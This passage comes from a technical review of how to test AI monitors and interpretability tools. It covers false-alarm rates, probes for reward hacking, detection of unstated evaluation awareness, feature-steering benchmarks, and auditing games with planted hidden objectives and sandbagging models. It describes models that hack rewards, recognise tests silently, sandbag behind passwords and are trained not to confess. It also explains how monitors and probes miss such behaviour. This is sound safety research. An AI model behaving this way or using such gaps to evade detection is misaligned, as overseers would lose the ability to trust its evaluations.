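If one session in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 sessions produce 94 correct alerts and about 8,700 false ones. Accuracy is also a poor measure on realistic data, because a monitor that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time.

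A high base rate can also make a monitor look good. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs when it tested three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. At those rates, at least 92% of alerts from the monitor in the table would be correct. The monitor could be very useful for finding faulty training tasks, one of the uses Goodfire proposes, but still swamp reviewers with false alerts if a company ran it on customers' sessions where the behaviour was rare.

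Those rates also depend on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire's description includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution word for word. Under a narrower definition, the measured rate of reward hacking would be lower, and some of the probes' correct alerts would count as false alarms. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that monitor the chain of thought. To check this claim, a tester needs labels from a third source, such as a record of what the agent did to the test files.

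For half of the alerts to be correct when one session in 1,000 is bad, the monitor in the table would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% while still catching 94% of bad sessions. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a tester would need to run about 3,200 good sessions without a false alarm. If the test had only 500 good sessions and no false alarms, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and at that rate only about 14% of alerts would be correct.

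Long sessions make false alarms more likely. Most probes score individual tokens, and the builder must combine those scores into one decision for the session. If the monitor raises an alert whenever any token exceeds the threshold, and each token has a false-alarm rate of p, then a good session of n tokens triggers an alert with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 tokens, and errors on different tokens are independent, a 1,000-token session has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors usually aren't independent, but the calculation shows the size of the problem. Testers should therefore measure false alarms on whole sessions of realistic length, not only on single tokens or short excerpts.

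A second check can make a monitor with many false alarms usable. Suppose a language-model judge reads every flagged session, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. The judge then confirms 85 of the 94 real cases among the 100,000 sessions, along with about 174 false alarms, so about a third of the final alerts are correct. It has to read fewer than 9,000 sessions instead of 100,000. These numbers hold only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. If harmless talk about cheating misleads both of them, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms, so the tester should measure the two stages together.

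### Detecting evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention

In the cases so far, the tester could find out which sessions were bad. This is much harder for unstated evaluation awareness, where the model recognizes a test without saying so. The usual measure is how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but that can fall while recognition rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking afterwards doesn't establish whether the model recognized the test during its original response, because the question may lead it to notice clues it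 had overlooked.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on Opus 4.6 by changing conditions in ways that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was being tested, then checking whether the NLA's output changed too. They didn't try to label individual responses. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and used the NLA to describe the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to an evaluation. If any of the 50 did, they counted the model as aware in that transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

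They tried three manipulations:

- Evaluations against real use. The measured rate of awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, the rate was 4%, or 2 transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering. The researchers subtracted activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt that said the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they sampled, adding this direction raised the measured rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
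- Realistic rewriting. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary use. An exam question about identifying a chemical compound, for example, became a message from somebody who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measured rate was the same or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

All three results went in the predicted direction, which is encouraging, but each has another possible explanation. Exam questions look different from real requests, so an NLA that only described the style of the text would also pass the first and third tests. The judge had to make a fine distinction, counting a reference to a "GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a science benchmark) but not a reference to an Indian chemistry exam. A model might represent a question as similar to GPQA without representing that it is being tested.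 Steering avoids part of this problem because it changes the activations directly, but it does so by adding an evaluation direction, so the NLA may only be describing what the researchers added.

The comparison with ordinary use is also rough. With 2 positives out of 50, the true rate for coding sessions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a measured rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary work. Because one description in 50 is enough for a positive, the result is also sensitive to rare errors. If errors were independent, one false reference in about 1,200 descriptions would produce a rate of 4%.

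One of the 16 evaluations allows the NLA measure to be checked against the model's own statements. In a scenario that gives it an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes said it suspected a test, more often than the NLA measure indicated. The random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand tokens. But the descriptions showed no awareness of a test even at tokens right next to the remark, so the NLA can miss a suspicion the model has just stated.

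Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, which is a reasonable reading of their results. They don't claim that the measure is calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. Their broader conclusion, that NLAs can detect unstated awareness, is less well supported if "detect" means deciding whether the model was aware in a particular transcript.

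### A model organism that marks its own awareness

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to provide the missing labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models. In the documents, X100 models print the section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen learned to do this, but it also discussed the rule at length in its reasoning. The researchers therefore used another model to remove these discussions from Qwen's responses, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. After this training, it mostly printed the sign without mentioning a test.

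What the organism is told strongly affects how often it prints the sign. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it printed the sign in 5% of responses. This rose to 94% when the system prompt said that it was being evaluated. When the prompt said that it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested. The organism could therefore connect the sign to the idea of evaluation, not only to particular question formats.

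The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which they asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They built all the tools on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each tool, measured just before the model began its reasoning. WildChat contains real conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain prompts with planted hints that the model is being tested.

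| Tool | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

No tool clearly beat chance on all four datasets. The BBH column is misleading because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the Jacobian lens and 0.56 for the oracle. These figures are still somewhat inflated, since the researchers picked the best versions using the same datasets. Much of the oracle's result may not come from its training, because the original Qwen model, given the same activations and questions without that training, reached a median of 0.58 in its best version.

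Four of the ten probes used a method similar to the one that worked so well on Anthropic's sleeper agents. Their directions came from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described an evaluation or real use. On this organism, their median AUROCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, and all four scored below 0.5 on WildChat. Steering with one of these directions could still change how often the sign appeared.

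The organism is a limited source of labels. Its sign appeared mostly on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test item (rank correlation 0.42). Where the original model had suspected that the user was testing it, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.09). The sign was therefore nearly universal on multiple-choice benchmarks and fairly rare on safety tests, although auditors probably worry more about suspicion of the user's purpose. On two tests of agents using tools, the organism seldom printed the sign even when told that it was being evaluated. So a tool could fail to predict the sign and still detect some forms of awareness.

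The training may also have changed the model's activations enough to weaken tools built on the original model. A tester could check this by running a probe for something simple, such as the language of a text, on both versions. If it works equally well on both, a general change in the activations is a less likely explanation for the failures. Donnelly and colleagues consider their test easy in other respects, because the organism relies on conspicuous clues and its habit of printing a sign is a kind of announcement. They also tested only one organism, so others might give different results.

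The two studies don't contradict each other, partly because the first tested differences between groups and the second tested individual predictions. A detector with an AUROC of 0.66 is poor at judging individual responses. But if its scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average scores of 200 aware and 200 unaware responses will differ by almost six standard errors. A tool can therefore respond correctly to all three of Anthropic's manipulations and still be nearly useless for deciding whether the model was aware in one transcript.

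Donnelly and colleagues didn't test NLAs, so their results can't show whether an NLA would do better than the other tools. The obvious next step is to run one on their organism and score each response against the sign, leaving out BBH. The NLA should start from the original Qwen model, because one that started from the organism could inherit its knowledge of the X100 documents and might then predict the sign because it had learned the rule for printing it.

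## Testing edits to a model's features

A direction that fails as a detector can still change what a model does, as happened with the organism that prints a section sign. An edit therefore needs a separate test, which involves changing the activations, running the model and measuring what happens.

### A procedure for testing an edit

The tester first has to specify the edit exactly. Adding a direction moves every activation by the same amount. Clamping an SAE feature sets it to a fixed strength α, whatever its strength z was before:

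h′ = h + (α − z)d

Here d is the feature's direction. In the toy network, the French contract has the activation (2.6, 0.7) and a French strength of 2.5. Clamping French at 4 gives (3.8, 1.6), while adding 4 times the direction gives (5.8, 3.1), so "strength 4" is ambiguous unless the method is also given. This formula also keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some tools pass only the reconstruction to the rest of the network, which adds the drop in prediction quality that loss recovery measures.

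The tester then needs three separate sets of prompts: one to find the direction, another to choose the layer and strength, and a third for the final result. On the second set, the tester should sweep the strength from the point where nothing happens to the point where the text falls apart, and publish the whole curve. At each strength there are four things to measure:

- the intended change, scored by a judge who doesn't know which responses come from the edited model
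- fluency
- general ability, such as accuracy on questions that have nothing to do with the concept
- unrelated behaviours, such as refusal.

Success at one strength on chosen examples is weak evidence that an edit works, because testing many settings makes a chance success likely. Suppose an edit does nothing, but scores are noisy enough that any one setting has a 5% chance of looking successful. If the errors are independent, trying 14 strengths gives a 51% chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95¹⁴), and trying each strength at four layers raises that to 94%. Choosing the prompts after seeing the results raises it further. Even a real success at a single strength does not show whether the effect grows with strength, how many other inputs respond, or what else the edit changed.

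Adding random directions of equal size tests whether an edit's effect depends on the feature's particular direction. Clamping a feature from z to α moves the activation by |α − z|, so the size of the random edit must vary from token to token to match. This control is fairly easy to beat because a random direction in an activation of 2,304 numbers typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature and may therefore barely affect anything the model uses. Edits to other features from the same SAE are a harder comparison.

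Comparing an edit with prompting and fine-tuning shows whether the edit is worth using. A company that wants a politer model has little reason to edit activations if a sentence in the system prompt works better. Whether a prompt works better matters much less to an auditor who wants to know which features a model relies on.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, the best-known comparison of this kind, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope features. They gave the methods that need labelled data 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

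Each method then had to work the concept into the model's answers to ten general instructions. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, used five instructions to choose the best one and tested it on the other five. A language-model judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

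If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. For example, a fluent passage about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question scores 2 for being about the bridge, 0 for answering the question and 2 for fluency. Its overall score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33.

| Method | What it does | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction, written by a language model, to include the concept | 0.894 |
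| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns small edits to activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that both detects and produces the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the direction of the feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.165 |
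| Probe | Adds the direction of a linear classifier | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE features. Simple difference vectors beat SAE features by less than the averages suggest, winning only 58.7% of head-to-head comparisons, with ties counted as half. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, is evidence that editing along a single direction can work much better than difference vectors or SAE features, but like a probe, it needs labelled examples.

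The benchmark also tested concept detection, and methods ranked very differently on detection than on steering. Probes had an average detection AUROC of 0.940 but were among the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled data to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A tester therefore can't choose a feature for steering by how well it detects a concept.

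With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. At the earlier layers, the concept score also rose and then fell as strength increased, so past a certain point, stronger steering weakened the intended effect too. A demonstration at one well-chosen strength would not show either pattern.

AxBench is harder on SAEs than on other methods in one respect. Its concepts are automatically generated descriptions of SAE features. If a description is wrong, the feature fails because it never represented that concept, while every other method can still learn the concept from examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result.

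### Replies to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested how much it would help to have better labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the users' tags, such as "baseball", as candidate labels for features of the larger Gemma model. They matched each feature to the tags that its activity predicted best. They then dropped tags with few posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. For each match they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, using cross-validation so that they never evaluated a strength on an instruction they had used to choose it.

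On several forums, SAE steering scored close to LoRA in AxBench but below prompting. On the concept score alone, it nearly matched prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their original labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench, which suggests that an easier test didn't cause the gain.

Jørgensen and Hansen show that some SAE features steer well, but an auditor may need a concept for which the SAE has no good feature. AxBench starts with a concept and requires the tool to produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the features that best match some tag. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA's score comes from the original AxBench labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because they were clearer to the model, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one steering strength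 for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gain.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some responses that clearly contained the concept. In a small trial with students, they found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method, but a tester should still check a sample of the judge's scores by hand. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

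### Swapping a feature between two inputs

AxBench rewards an edit for producing a concept and penalizes it little for changing other things. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed a stricter test in *RAVEL*, and SAEBench includes a version of it. They ran Llama 2 7B on a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced the value of the supposed continent feature with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. If the feature represents the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

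For a single direction d of length 1, the swap is:

h′ = h + (h\*·d − h·d)d

where h\* is the activation from the Tokyo prompt. Most edits can push a feature to values that no text produces. A swap uses a value from a real input, although its combination with everything else about Paris may still be new to the model.

RAVEL covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities, and tests each method on entities or prompts that it didn't use to find the feature. One score, Cause, is the share of swaps that change the target attribute correctly. Another, Iso, is the share that leave other attributes alone. The overall score is their average:

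| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS uses labelled examples to learn directions that give the right answer when their values are swapped between inputs, and multi-task DAS also trains them to leave other attributes unchanged. The Cause score measures whether an edit changes the target attribute, and the Iso score measures whether it leaves the others alone. An edit that did nothing would average about 50% across the two, because it would never change the target and never disturb anything else. The SAE edits' average was no better than that, so testers should report Cause and Iso separately.

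A low Iso score doesn't always mean the tool is flawed. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language could be separated from continent. When several different methods fail on the same pair, the model may represent the two attributes together.

*MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the intermediate steps of a task. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If the tester replaces the feature for the carried digit with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the supposed procedure would produce. The table gives some of the results, averaged over layers.

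| Method | Continent of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 2B | Carried digit, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75% | 77% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 68% | 63% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 51% | 38% |
| Whole activation | 53% | 44% | 35% |

DAS had an advantage because it was trained to optimise the same quantity that the benchmark measures. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer and more damaging to SAEs. Mueller and colleagues used labelled examples to select the best neurons and SAE features, so bad automatic descriptions can't explain why the SAE features did no better than neurons. Imperfect reconstruction might partly explain this result.

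On Gemma, every method did about as well as chance at finding the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not use a carried digit at all, or may represent it in a form that isn't a direction. A failed swap can therefore mean that the tester is wrong about how the model does the task, which is worth checking before rejecting the tool.

### More favourable evidence

In February 2026, *Science* published a more optimistic study by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. They extracted directions for hundreds of concepts from language models and from models that also process images. The directions worked across human languages, and the researchers could combine them to steer towards several concepts at once. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Steering sometimes improved a model's performance more than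 prompting, the main control, did. This differs from AxBench's ranking, so which method works better probably depends on the concepts, the models and how researchers find the directions. The study used labelled examples to find its directions, so it supports steering in general more than SAEs.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, EACL 2026) provides better evidence for SAEs. The researchers tried to remove concepts from Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, using five datasets. As controls, they used the models' own neurons in place of SAE features, and full masking, which sets a unit to zero. SAE features gave more precise control than neurons when the researchers suppressed them only partly.

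Their new method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, compares a unit's activity with its distributions when the concept is present and when it is absent. It suppresses the unit heavily if the activity is typical of text containing the concept, and only slightly if it is typical of other text. The method removed concepts effectively with the smallest rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. However, perplexity is a limited check on side effects because it averages over many tokens, so a model could lose a narrow skill with little change in perplexity.

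The white-box audits by Cyberey and colleagues are the strongest case for using steering to learn about a model. On the credit-scoring task, changing the stated gender moved Llama 3.1 8B's rate of "bad credit" predictions by only 0.7 percentage points. Steering along a gender direction gave a sensitivity of 5.1 points, with men judged the worse risks. The gap was large enough to need explaining, even though the figures are in different units. The first is a difference between groups, and the second is a slope per unit of steering strength.

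Cyberey and colleagues used four controls:

- Tasks with little bias. On college admissions and medical diagnosis, where changing the text showed differences below one point for most models, steering also found little. The method therefore doesn't report bias everywhere.
- A second source of directions. A gender direction from a different dataset gave 4.8 points instead of 5.1.
- First names. When the researchers removed the stated gender and inserted names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the difference was 4.3 points, close to the steering result.
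- Other variables. Steering changed the influence of factors such as credit history by at most 0.01, measured as a share of the variation in the output. Inserting names changed it by up to 0.07.

The name test, which uses ordinary inputs, also resolved conflicting results for a finance model. Steering and the stated gender had given results in opposite directions, and the name test matched steering.

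The results on race are less secure. For Saul-7B, a legal model, steering towards the direction for Black speakers raised conviction rates by 19.7 points, but a direction from a second dataset raised them by only 4.6. The two directions came from different layers and had different scales. Changing the defendant's dialect gave a difference of 2.9 points, while stating the defendant's race gave a difference of 14.7 points with the opposite sign. The model's verdicts may well depend on race, but the size of the effect is unknown. The main experiments also didn't test a random direction of equal size, so they don't show how much steering in any direction would change the verdicts.

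Planting a behaviour in a model lets researchers test an edit whose success is otherwise hard to observe. Evaluators would like to steer a model into acting as if it were deployed, but a steered model that no longer mentions tests may still detect them. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that it writes Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes) during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means it is being tested. Further training strengthened the habit. The type hints then showed whether the model was acting as if it were being tested or deployed.

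Steering made the model write code as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present. The researchers had built the direction from the original model, before this training, so it could not have encoded the new rule about type hints. This control is worth copying because an evaluator of a real model wouldn't know which behaviours change under test. A tester should also check that steering doesn't suppress type hints in general, for instance by asking the steered model for them explicitly. Even if steering passes this check, the researchers planted the habit it changed, and natural changes in behaviour under test may depend on other features.

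### How edits mislead

Strong edits can produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training. The model may then behave differently because it is malfunctioning, and a tester could mistake the change for evidence about the feature. A drop in refusals, for example, is weak evidence if the model can no longer understand the request. To catch this, the tester can compare the lengths of edited activations with the normal range, and check whether the effect appears at strengths that ordinary text produces. The tester can learn little about how the model normally works from an effect that appears only far outside that range.

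An average can also hide uneven effects across inputs. Suppose an edit raises the number of honest answers from 50 to 70 out of 100. It may have made 20 dishonest answers honest, or it may have made 35 dishonest answers honest and 15 honest answers dishonest. Anyone who relies on the edit for a single answer needs to know which, so testers should report changes in both directions. Anthropic's edit to a planned rhyme, for example, worked only about half the time. That is decent evidence that the NLA's description captured something the model used, but when the edit fails on a particular verse, the tester can't tell whether the description was wrong, the activation was rebuilt poorly, or the model had another way to produce the same word.

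Side effects are likely where a model represents two things together, such as a city's country and its language. They are easy to miss because a tester finds only those that the control behaviours cover. An edit meant to make a model more open can have harmful side effects, and in some audits steering towards honesty has misled the investigators.

Finally, an edit can work even if the feature's description is wrong, so successful steering does not confirm a feature's label, although Jørgensen and Hansen suggest it does. For example, a feature for American sports in general might be mislabeled "baseball" and still make the model write about baseball, and a judge who looks only for baseball would pass it. A better test is to give the judge the steered responses without the label, along with a list of similar candidates such as basketball and cricket, and see which one the judge picks. The tester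 should also check what the feature does on texts where the label doesn't apply.

The risk grows with the flexibility of the method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on MIB, in which one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average score for a city's continent from 75% to as much as 84%. But the organisers warn that a sufficiently expressive method can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, because the method may learn to compute the attribute itself. They call for more controls. One option is to train the same method on a copy of the model with random weights. If its swaps still succeed there, the method is computing the attribute itself, and its success on the real model isn't evidence that the model uses that attribute.

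## Running audits on models with planted behaviours

A tool can pass all of these tests and still be little help to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Auditing games test this directly by measuring how much the tool helps investigators find a planted behaviour.

### The steps of a game

1. Plant the behaviour. Researchers usually fine-tune an existing model, either on conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it.
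2. Check that the behaviour appears. The builders measure how often it occurs on new prompts that should trigger it, and on matching prompts that should not.
3. Train the model not to confess. A newly planted model often admits to its behaviour when asked, which would make the game too easy. The builders collect these confessions and train the model to give innocent answers instead.
4. Blind the investigators. Nobody who searches for the behaviour should know how the builders trained the model.
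5. Vary the tools, and keep the investigators, the time and the number of queries the same.
6. Grade the findings. The grader compares each report with a description of the behaviour that the builders wrote in advance.

A model can show the planted behaviour reliably and still be damaged in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) therefore proposes checking that the model keeps its general knowledge, can still hold a conversation, and shows no obvious traces of the training in its written reasoning or activations. In one example, a model learned to decide whether to buy a car by a secret rule. Its builders had trained it to answer only "yes" or "no", and it gave no reasons when asked. An investigator who can only ask questions does badly against such a model, so a tool that reads activations may look better by comparison than it is.

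### Anthropic's game

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the auditing game that most later ones build on. They invented 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents presenting these biases as real, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours share only one feature, which is that the documents presented them as earning high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

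A planted model doesn't always pass this check. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama version generalised worse to the held-out biases when they trained it to imitate high-scoring answers than when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. A model that fails may have learned only a list of habits, in which case an auditor who reported a hidden objective would be wrong, even if the report matched the builders' description.

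Four teams investigated the Claude model. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. Each had found the small part of the training data that described the biases, and could then read the full list or ask the model about it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. This alone is weak evidence that data access matters, because if access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The stronger evidence is that the other three teams all found the answer through the training data.

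SAEs helped the best-performing team, in which one researcher found the crucial data in 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features. One was most active on training documents about reward-model biases. Searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well. The feature may therefore have been active only because the sentence and the documents were about the same topic, and not because the method had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding, as Anthropic first thought.

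The SAE did better on another example. When the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, a search of the training data for similar texts turned up only other recipes. The features active during the recipe included some for reward-model biases, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the researchers had also trained their SAEs on the planted documents, which an outside auditor could seldom do. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the four teams compared. It has since used the same model to test NLAs.

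### A game with harmless models

Anthropic's teams knew that something was wrong with their model, but real auditors don't know in advance whether anything is wrong. A false alarm could lead a developer to hold back a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore mixed harmless models with models that sandbag, or conceal their abilities during tests.

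A red team trained five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a "password". The password let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. One, Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned to imitate one with 8 billion, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools. The red team also gave several models harmless habits designed to cause false alarms.

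A blue team of three or four people then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every harmless model, and support its accusations with understandable evidence.

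| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches between languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling them all harmless. One of the models, Yew, was a copy of the small model that the team had been given as a trustworthy reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a more capable model and found Yew's failures suspicious.

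Taylor and colleagues suspect that the 90% rule encouraged the team to exaggerate its estimates. A game can avoid this by using the Brier score, the average of (p − y)² over all models, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a sandbagging model and 0 for a harmless one. Lower scores are better, and investigators get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The estimates in the table score 0.63 for the first phase and 0.45 for the second, while answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25.

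The deception probes were more accurate than the team's conclusions. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but the team didn't rely on them. It had some reason not to, since the probes also responded to harmless double negatives and the team had no clean way to remove these false positives. Maple's scores looked high too, but only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. One useful precaution was to tell each model to underperform on purpose and check whether its probe scores rose. Oak's did not, so the team ignored that probe.

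Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was the most useful method. It raised Cedar's scores so sharply that the team changed its mind. It would also have raised Oak's success on hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it. However, the method can produce false alarms. It raised the science benchmark score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points.

The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew the answers. They used Goodfire's published SAE for the original Llama model. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal tended to be among the most active more often in Cedar and Oak than in the original. But on the same tests, the original model's most active feature was for refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. A blinded team could easily have taken that as a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues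 remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

### AuditBench

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with an investigator agent, which solved Anthropic's game in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, but pooling findings from many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

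*AuditBench* applies this approach to 56 models, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. It covers 14 planted behaviours, including flattering the user, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and writing code that passes tests by hardcoding the answers. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two methods of planting it and two methods of training the model not to confess to it.

- Planting. Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 showed the behaviour. The others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown it.
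- Training against confession. An automated interrogator drew out confessions, and another model rewrote them as innocent answers. Half of the models then learned to imitate the rewritten answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the others, the builders used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also treats the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

According to the March 2026 post announcing *AuditBench*, models whose behaviours were planted with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the second stage of training, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations. The second stage, KTO, reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. The builders later found that in 11.2% of their KTO training pairs, the text to be learned was a user's message, so some of the models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. They corrected the data,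 retrained those models and repeated every experiment. The results below come from the revised paper and differ slightly from those in the post, where the success rate without any special tool was about 37%.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones surpassed long ago. It can always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also has one of 12 tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judges whether any is right. The researchers ran it 16 times with each tool on each target model, or 896 times per tool.

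This grading doesn't penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses, and every model has a planted behaviour to find. The success rates therefore don't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model, which was the blue team's main problem in the sandbagging game.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
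| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None (the default) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text without any chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. "Scaffolded" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Petri is a separate auditing system that had already tested each target in many invented scenarios.

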